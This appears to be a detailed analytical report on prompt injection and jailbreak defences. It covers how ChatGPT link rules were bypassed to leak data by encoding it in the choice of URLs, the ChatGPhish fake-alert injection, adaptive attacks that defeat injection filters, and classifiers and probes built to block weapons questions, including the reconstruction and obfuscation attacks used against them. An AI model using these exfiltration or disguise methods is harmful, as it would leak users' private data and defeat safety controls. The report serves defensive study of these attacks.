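Information theory puts a number on this. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a choice among N distinguishable requests can carry up to

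log2 N bits.

With 32 permitted addresses, each request carries up to 5 bits, because log2 32 = 5. With one address for each letter and digit, there are 36 addresses, and each request carries up to about 5.2 bits. A series of k requests, each chosen freely from the same N addresses, carries up to k × log2 N bits.

Suppose the mailbox contains a six-digit login code, which has a million possible values. Four requests, each to one of 32 listed addresses, can form 32^4 = 1,048,576 different sequences, which is enough to identify the code. All four requests could comply with a rule against altering addresses.

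The ban did slow the leak, because an altered address can carry a whole paragraph in one request, while spelling out the same paragraph takes hundreds of requests. This makes long documents harder to steal and the traffic easier to notice. It does little to protect passwords, names and login codes, which are short and often what a thief wants most.

A rule can bound the leak only by limiting both how many choices the model has and how many times it can choose. In 2024, according to Schwartzman, ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt. Ten choices from a list of 32 still carry 50 bits, enough for any fifteen-digit number. Even a single address leaks one bit if the model can choose whether to open it. The leak is zero only when private data has no influence on outgoing requests, and systems that track where data came from try to ensure this.

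### The public-index rule

OpenAI described a broader rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026). OpenAI had considered a list of trusted websites but rejected it because trusted sites often redirect visitors elsewhere, as Tenable had shown with Bing. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

Under the new rule, ChatGPT may open a link automatically if its exact address is already in OpenAI's index of public web addresses. OpenAI builds this index with a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT must either look for another source or show the user a warning and wait for approval. As far as Embrace The Red could establish, an address that a user types into a conversation also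 counts as safe for that conversation.

Under the earlier ban, an attacker could invent a set of addresses and put them in an email. Now the crawler must have already found those addresses on the public web. An address that existed before the conversation is very unlikely to contain anything from it, so the rule covers every way of writing private data into an address and doesn't depend on recognising any of them.

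The only guarantee OpenAI claims is that the rule prevents the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when fetching something. OpenAI doesn't claim that a page's content is trustworthy, that a site won't try to deceive the user, or that browsing is safe in general. It expects attackers to adapt and calls the work an ongoing problem, "not a one-time fix".

The wording of the guarantee matters because the choice of which public address to open can still reveal data that none of the addresses contains. Rehberger notes that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 pages in the index, enough to assign one to each letter and digit, and that an attacker could extend this encoding to thousands of pages. With 4,096 pages, each request would carry up to 12 bits. He described this leak in 2023, and Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's technical paper on the rule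 points it out.

He suggests forbidding the agent to open the same address twice in a session. By itself, this rule barely limits an attacker sending a short message. The agent can still open four different addresses from a list of 32 in 32 × 31 × 30 × 29 = 863,040 sequences, which is enough to encode 19.7 bits instead of 20. If the requests arrive out of order, as he says they may, the attacker learns only which four addresses the agent opened, and the message shrinks to about 15 bits. The rule limits long messages more, because the attacker runs out of unused addresses.

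He also worries that OpenAI's developers may not apply the check everywhere. He noticed a stronger url_safe check around August 2025, yet ZombieAgent worked in late September, so the rules apparently differed between parts of ChatGPT.

The rule also inconveniences honest users. Some site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to those sites. OpenAI's January post doesn't report how often harmless links set off a warning, so nobody outside the company can measure the rule's false positives.

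OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains why the company put so much effort into controlling what information leaves ChatGPT. The best injections now resemble the tricks that people play on customer-service staff, and filters on incoming text usually miss them because spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie. OpenAI therefore wants to limit the damage when a trick succeeds. It says, without giving numbers, that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that the link check, now called Safe Url, catches cases where the model is persuaded.

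### ChatGPhish

On 29 May 2026 the security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, which describes an attack on people who ask ChatGPT to summarise a web page. The researchers added instructions to a page and opened it in Firefox, which can pass a page's text to ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, then added a fake security alert with a working link to a site the researchers had chosen. In other versions the alert contained a QR code, which a victim would scan with a phone, where the computer's protections don't apply.

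The ChatGPhish attack doesn't need to put private data in a web address. The victim reads an alert that looks like part of ChatGPT, follows the link and could then type in a password. OpenAI had said in January that its rule didn't cover such deception, so the attack doesn't refute the guarantee, but it shows how a thief can still get the victim's password while the guarantee holds.

The images are harder to reconcile with the rule. ChatGPT loaded them automatically from storage under the attacker's control, and Permiso reported this to OpenAI about three months after the company had described its index. Permiso doesn't discuss the index, and there are at least three possible explanations:

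- The crawler may already have recorded the image addresses, which stood on public pages. In that case the rule worked as designed.
- ChatGPT may have treated the page text from Firefox as the user's own message, and so accepted every address in it.
- This part of ChatGPT may not have applied the check.

The second and third would be real holes. Permiso's tests can't distinguish between the three, and they didn't extract anything from a conversation. Loading an image revealed the victim's IP address, browser type and when ChatGPT produced the answer. An attacker could use these to confirm that a particular target had read a particular page.

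OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the problem in the first report, dated 29 April. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May. The bug programme first classed it as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that OpenAI already knew of the issue. Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and lists no reply.

### Whether link rules can only react

Schwartzman argued in 2024 that as long as ChatGPT opens arbitrary addresses, there will "always be a cat and mouse game" in which OpenAI blocks one leak and attackers find the next. In eWeek's *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, Pascal Geenens of Radware similarly called ZombieAgent evidence of "a critical structural weakness". Radware has an interest in this view because it sells protection for AI agents, but the dates mostly support it.

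| Rule | Start | First known leak past it | Time it held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check each image address | December 2023 | The same day | None |
| Open only addresses in the prompt | By June 2024 | June 2024 | Unknown |
| Never alter an address | Probably August 2025 | 26 September 2025 | About seven weeks |
| Open only indexed or user-supplied addresses | Described January 2026 | Acknowledged in OpenAI's own paper | None for leaks by choice of address |

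OpenAI's third rule was arguably worse than reactive, because it addressed the form of the latest attack when researchers had already described the cause. Rehberger had leaked text character by character 21 months before the ZombieAgent report, and Schwartzman had shown 15 months before it that choosing among unaltered addresses was enough to leak text.

The fourth rule fits the argument less well. OpenAI didn't write it against a particular trick, and an attacker can't beat it by encoding the data differently. For addresses that ChatGPT opens automatically, the rule nearly closes one class of leak, in which the address itself contains private text, provided that the crawler never sees private data and every part of ChatGPT uses the check. Data can still leak through the choice of which address to open. OpenAI knew this when it published the rule, and accepted a slow leak so that ChatGPT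 could keep browsing.

Some companies have instead removed the routes attackers use to send data out. Microsoft did this for images in May 2023. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described an attack on Anthropic's Claude that had extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by stopping its page-fetching tool from following links found in the pages it had fetched.

OpenAI now offers an option of this kind too. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network. Even if an injection succeeds, the attacker can't learn anything from live requests. OpenAI states in *Lockdown Mode* that injected text can still distort an answer. The company announced the setting in February 2026 and was extending it to personal accounts by June, but says most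 users don't need it.

In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, OpenAI warns that even in Lockdown Mode, data may escape through apps the user has left enabled, combinations of features OpenAI didn't foresee, or techniques nobody has discovered yet.

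## Filters trained on past attacks and tested by attackers who adapt

OpenAI mostly wrote its link rules in response to one attack at a time. A developer can also train a classifier on examples of an attack so that it learns what they have in common, hoping it will block variants nobody has written yet. The best experimental results for this kind of patching date from 2024, and a much harsher test of similar defences followed in October 2025.

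### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took the view that no defence stops every jailbreak, since people had publicly broken even the best ones within hours of release. They asked how well a company could protect its models by watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind after seeing a handful of examples.

Their method first generates more examples of an observed jailbreak. A language model summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak, then writes new prompts that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. The team had Llama-3.1-70B make 1,000 attempts for each strategy, though some of the resulting prompts copied the strategy poorly.

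They then retrained Llama Guard 2, a classifier for incoming requests, on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones. They adjusted its threshold to keep the overall refusal rate unchanged, so that the filter couldn't score better just by blocking more requests.

The test used six strategies, such as writing requests in cipher or escalating gradually over a conversation. For each one, the team prepared new attacks of the kind the filter had trained on and a variant absent from its training. For example, a filter trained on two simple ciphers was tested on Morse code.

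After one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6% on the familiar kind and 93.6% on the variants, across three target models. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time if it was the familiar kind and 3.2% if it was a variant. Much of the reduction came from the multiplication step. With only the original examples to train on, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% with all the generated copies.

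Peng and colleagues also tried the narrowest sort of patch, a list of text patterns. It cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but did much worse than the retrained classifier on variants of them. So a trained filter can generalise well beyond its training examples, which a pattern list can't.

However, the team chose the variants in advance, and no attacker probed the retrained filter and tried again. They warn that attackers who know the method might design attacks around it. The small rise in refusals of harmless requests is also weak evidence that false positives are rare. Those requests came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose makers had already removed inappropriate content, so few would have resembled an attack. The past-tense repair caused false positives on borderline requests, which this test mostly left out.

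### Twelve defences and a patient attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took 12 recent defences and attacked each with methods chosen for it. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They complained that people who propose defences usually test them on a fixed list of old attacks, or on an automated search too weak to find new ones. The 12 fall into four types:

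- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a safety prompt tuned against known jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign each train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor check text for signs of an attack.
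- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as evidence of an injection. MELON runs the agent again with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent still takes the same action, the outside text probably caused it.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2%, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against it. They also reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and they succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ and Data Sentinel.

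For the other seven, they published results with the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack in the table is one standard injection that they ran themselves, so its success rates can differ from those in the original papers. The adaptive attack is an automated search that revises its injection after each failure, up to 800 times.

| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
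| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Many of the injections that beat the filters read like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail. Two of these filters already cut the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half. PromptGuard barely reduced that number, but it stopped almost no injections.

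The team left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the system settles its plan before it reads any outside text. In most of the test scenarios, an injection would certainly have failed against such a design because it couldn't change the plan. They add that these designs suit only a limited range of tasks. Their results are therefore evidence against defences that depend on a model or filter handling hostile text correctly, but not against architectural restrictions.

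### Why PIGuard scored both 0% and 71%

The benchmark had 80 scenarios, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. The fixed attack worked in 24 of them without a defence and in none with PIGuard. This result doesn't show whether PIGuard would stop attackers who adapt to it.

The adaptive search succeeded in all 80 scenarios without a defence, typically after 13 tries. PIGuard reduced this to about 57 scenarios and raised the typical number of tries in successful attacks to 46. PIGuard was useful against this particular attack method, but the search still succeeded in most scenarios.

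Both scores can be right because they measure different things. Let s(a) be 1 if attack a succeeds and 0 if it fails. A fixed test with n attacks reports an average over its list:

(s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)) / n.

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one attack that works, so a defence's security depends on the maximum success rate s(a) over every attack a the attacker could write. Training a filter on the listed attacks can bring the average of s(a) over that list to zero while the maximum over all possible attacks stays at 1. A fixed test measures how well a defence covers known attacks, so testers use an adaptive test to search for the attacks it misses.

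By this standard, the 93.6% in *Rapid Response* is an average over a longer list. It supports the claim that a filter can cover close variants of a known attack, and the later study doesn't contradict that.

The average can be misleading. For example, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the fixed attack in every scenario, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of them. Testing a new filter on GPT-5 Mini with only that fixed injection would have produced a perfect score even if the filter did nothing.

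The 71% isn't a forecast of how often real attacks would succeed. The search received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a company would normally keep private. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They accept that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. The search was not the strongest possible attack, however, so a better one might have succeeded in some of the 23 scenarios where it failed.

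### Human attackers

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions, but not the model's name or whether a defence was in place. They still beat every challenge.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the people collectively succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario, while the search got one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

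Most submissions still failed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, MELON cut the success rate from 11.1% of submissions to 0.4%, a large improvement if most attackers resemble the typical participant. But these rates are erratic. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so differences in their skill and effort probably explain the rise.

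### Newer models and combined filters

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. In May 2026 Cisco published tests of 15 newer closed models, described in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Cisco compared single harmful prompts with conversations in which the attacker reframes the request after a refusal.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was still there. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4, from 3.6% to 16.2% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 18.1% to 73.3% on Gemini 3 Pro. (Despite the title, these attacks are jailbreaks.)

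For Amazon's Nova Micro, the attack success rate fell instead, from 64.9% with single prompts to 30.9% in conversations. Cisco's conversations were a weak attack on that model, and an adaptive test is only as good as its attacker. The lower rate doesn't make Nova Micro safer against a persistent attacker, who could go back to the single prompts.

Combining several filters is a common answer to these results. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the idea on prompt-shield, an open-source toolkit by the same author. One of its detectors, which recognises reworded versions of known attacks, caught 19 of 20 injections, but none of the 20 once the attacker adapted to its table of synonyms. A second detector's catch rate also fell, from 100% to zero, but the full set of detectors caught all 20 of the attacks that had evaded this second detector.

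That is encouraging, but the numbers are tiny, and the attacker had adapted to one detector and wasn't trying to beat the whole set. Nasr and colleagues attacked several guardrails at once and still got past them.

### Patching as a routine

A developer who expects new attacks to get through can still shorten the time each one works. Suppose attackers need 30 days after each patch to find another bypass. If the developer then takes 81 days to fix it, as OpenAI did with ZombieAgent, the system is vulnerable for 81 days in every 111, or 73% of the time. If the fix takes one day, the system is vulnerable 3% of the time.

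Peng and colleagues say this policy makes sense only if the company notices the attack and each failure does limited harm. In their experiment, they assume that the company can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it. Fast patching suits spam or a scam that needs hundreds of conversations. It is much less reassuring for weapons instructions, because a patch can't remove an answer that somebody has already saved.

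Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers aim to block dangerous subjects however the attacker asks, but Anthropic still had to patch a bypass of Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

Finding the attacks before anyone else does is better still. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed, but training against attacks that a search kept updating made models robust, at least to the kinds of attack the search covered. In December 2025 OpenAI described a similar method for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. It used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to build an automated attacker, then trained the agent against the injections the attacker found. A developer has a clear advantage over outside attackers because it can keep attacking its own agent without being banned.

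Google said in June 2025 that attackers too were increasingly automating their work, and that these adaptive attacks made baseline defences ineffective, according to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Multi-Layered Defenses to Secure GenAI from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). Google said its own layered defences were meant to make attacks harder and more expensive, which is a more modest aim than closing a class of attacks.

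Finding more attacks to train on doesn't necessarily make the training better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers a study in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained a copy of it on each tool's successful attacks.

| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks found | Worst result after retraining, on unseen attacks |
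| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. The difference in the final column is 19 tasks versus 11, out of 40, which could be luck, but the same thing happened in three of the four setups. The researchers think both tools kept reusing a trick once it worked. Each tool had a check meant to force variety, but the check compared wording, and one tool could pass it by changing capital letters.

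This seems to conflict with *Rapid Response*, where training on a thousand copies of one attack made the filter much stronger. The results differ because the studies used different kinds of test attacks. Peng and colleagues tested their filter on relatives of the attacks it had trained on, and copies help with those. The 2026 study used attacks that were new to both retrained models, so more copies of an old attack are of little use.

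The same researchers then built PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had picked these tasks because simple attacks succeeded on all of them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 65% compared with 62%. This is the best recent evidence that retraining can protect against attack techniques and not just particular phrasings, although the models were small and some attacks still succeeded.

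### Prompt injection at the end of 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, is the most recent independent comparison of the large commercial models. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests and keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data.

Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close to both, according to iAfrica. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate near the other end, 64.7%, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, well below the 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Whatever Google and Anthropic do to harden their models clearly helps a lot.

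Other companies may be catching up with Anthropic. Schneier noted that the best model from any other company on the benchmark in July 2026 was Muse Spark at 16.5%, against 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan has since moved to version 2.0 of the test, so the July and December percentages aren't comparable, but Google led in December and did not in July.

Still, the test behind Argon's 2.3% may have been largely fixed. The July version consisted of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). People had to adapt to a model to invent attacks like these, but a benchmark that replays them doesn't adapt to the model it is testing. If version 2.0 works the same way, Argon's score measures its resistance to attacks that worked on other models, and a skilled attacker with a week to study Argon would probably exceed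 2.3%.

Gray Swan's contests come closer to that situation. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports on one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against every model. In a broader contest in November 2026, Gray Swan recorded a success rate of 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to attack, and 11.4% against Nemotron, again the easiest.

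The attacks are changing as well. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned at the tracker's launch that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models wrongly treat as genuine instructions. A developer can train on those passages too, once it has seen enough of them.

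## Classifiers that block a subject rather than a technique

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn to recognize forbidden information, so they should block it even when an attacker invents a new disguise. Filters such as PIGuard learn what attacks look like, so an attack that looks different can get past them.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the method, which they intended to block access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A non-expert trying to make such a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and couldn't check them, so a jailbreak that works once or twice is of limited use. They therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which they defined as approaches that reliably get highly detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain.

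### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which subjects are allowed and forbidden. In the chemistry version, the model may explain high-school chemistry and list common medications, but it may not help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals or scale up their production. The allowed subjects matter as much as the forbidden ones, because without them the classifier tends to block too much.

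Anthropic turned the rules into training data in several steps:

1. A model without refusal training wrote questions covering each rule, then wrote harmless and harmful answers to them.
2. Another model removed any answers that were accidental refusals.
3. Anthropic varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once.
4. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreaks invented further attacks.
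5. Anthropic added harmless text collected from contractors, to teach the classifier what to leave alone.

If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate the data again. The data includes known jailbreaks, so the method isn't completely independent of technique. But the jailbreaks are there to vary how a forbidden subject is presented, and the label on each example depends on the subject.

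### Filters on both sides of the model

Anthropic trained two language models on this data as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads only the answer. Because the output classifier might not be able to decode an answer written in code, Anthropic also gave the input classifier a rule about a technique, training it to block prompts that set up a code for the answer.

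After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it appears. Later in training, Anthropic increasingly scored the classifier on its highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where a single estimate above the threshold stops the answer permanently.

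### A paid challenge to break the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. They had to get answers to ten weapons questions, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

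None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

The result is impressive, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The best attackers also mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. They either reworded a question until it was nearly harmless or got a very long answer that scored points because of its length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest.

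One report did seem to answer everything, but only because a programming error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the harmful text.

How much this improves safety depends on how many steps an attacker needs help with. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which building a weapon takes many steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each. An attacker who needed detailed answers on ten independent steps would have a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of getting them all. They present the model only as an illustration, and it doesn't describe a trained chemist who is stuck on one step and can find the other nine in books.

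### A version with fewer false alarms

Sharma and colleagues built the second version with smaller classifiers, adjusted thresholds and a much longer list of harmless subjects. This version protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers.

The 5,681 attacks in this test used techniques and transformations that Anthropic had left out of the variations in the training data. Some were entirely new, and some were aimed at systems with classifiers. This is good evidence that a subject classifier can block a type of disguise that wasn't in its training data. By comparison, OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard apparently reacted to the DAN prompts and not to the questions inside them.

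On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions. When Anthropic applied the same method to the broader set of weapons rules, the false-positive rate on claude.ai was about 1.74%, so how often honest users are wrongly blocked depends heavily on how broad the rules are.

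The automated attacks were fixed in advance, and the bug-bounty participants never tried to break this version. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that its results may therefore look better than they would have if attackers had targeted it directly.

### Hiding the subject

Further testing at Anthropic found ways past the input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless material and has the model put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in metaphors or code words that a classifier can't interpret without the question.

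Both attacks hide the subject from the classifier while leaving it clear to the model. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, here between a model and its filter. A subject classifier can block a disguised request only if it recognises the subject, and a large model can recognise a subject under more disguises than a small classifier can.

The disguises also made the answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were little reassured, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced accuracy less. The later finding that jailbroken Claude models keep most of their abilities supports this concern.

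An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, replaced the two classifiers. If the user writes in the question that a "food flavouring" stands for a reagent, the classifier has that information when it checks the answer. The safeguards then needed about 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read every answer.

To reduce computation, a smaller classifier checks all exchanges first and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the better classifier. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

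### Reading the model instead of the text

The third change was to use an activation probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which represent what it has made of the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · x + b).

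Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model computes x anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues based on Google's open Gemma models, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

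A probe may also have an advantage when a prompt disguises its subject. The model has to interpret a disguised question to answer it, and the question's real meaning may show in the model's activations even when the text looks harmless.

Training a probe to score individual tokens is difficult because each label shows only whether a whole exchange is harmful. A dangerous answer may begin with the same harmless sentence as a safe one, and ordinary training would push the probe to give that sentence a harm score of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most of the weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that a single odd word couldn't get an exchange flagged. Both changes helped, and combining them worked best.

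In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Participants in another bounty programme attacked each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

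| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Cost of safeguards, old version = 100 | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the old version still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

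The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the old version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if they occurred at random, there would be a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The table therefore doesn't show that the final version is stronger than the one before it, though it may well be the strongest. No participant found a universal jailbreak in the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

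Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their rebuilt copy of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the redesign, perhaps the thresholds, the data or the way they measured refusals.

### Google's probes for Gemini

In the same month, Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), which describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This subject is hard to block because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

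The probes' main problem was that those trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and training directly on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results. One reason for the failure is that many probes average their token scores over the whole prompt. Suppose each of 50 harmful tokens scores +10 and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is +4.5 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same 50 harmful tokens leave the average at about −0.9, and the probe misses them.

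Kramár and colleagues used the highest score instead of the average, so that harmless text can't dilute the harmful part. Another version averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages. The new designs worked much better on long prompts, even though their training data contained none. Broad generalisation also needed varied training data.

The probes did less well on jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, problems that Kramár and colleagues say they haven't fully solved. They also report that their methods don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They tested only input filters, so they don't know how well the same designs would work on Gemini's answers.

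A probe can at least select which prompts to send to a filter that uses more compute. In the combined system, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the roughly 8% of prompts with middling scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into its Gemini products.

### FAR.AI's comparison of July 2026

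Anthropic and Google each tested their own filters with their own attacks, so the filters are hard to compare. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports in detail on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which compares models on the same attacks.

They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as a blank to be filled in within a made-up technical manual. The rest add something, such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up question. Because companies patch prompts that circulate widely, the team expected exact copies to do badly and wrote new versions using the same mechanisms. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks.

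FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced attacker had put together. It tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24 more if the attack succeeded on at least half, and then on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

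| Model | Universal, random attacks | Universal, expert's attacks | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. People who checked a sample of the answers found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the threshold. The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating what an attacker would spend.

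Even if none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share could be as high as about 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. It notes that these attacks are often the most effective against well-defended models.

Nor does the ranking take account of refusals to honest users, which matters because Fable 5 has a wide safety margin.

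FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the expert found about as many on the newer model, or more. Whatever xAI did for biology worked against a wide range of techniques, but it did not reduce the number of jailbreaks found for explosives.

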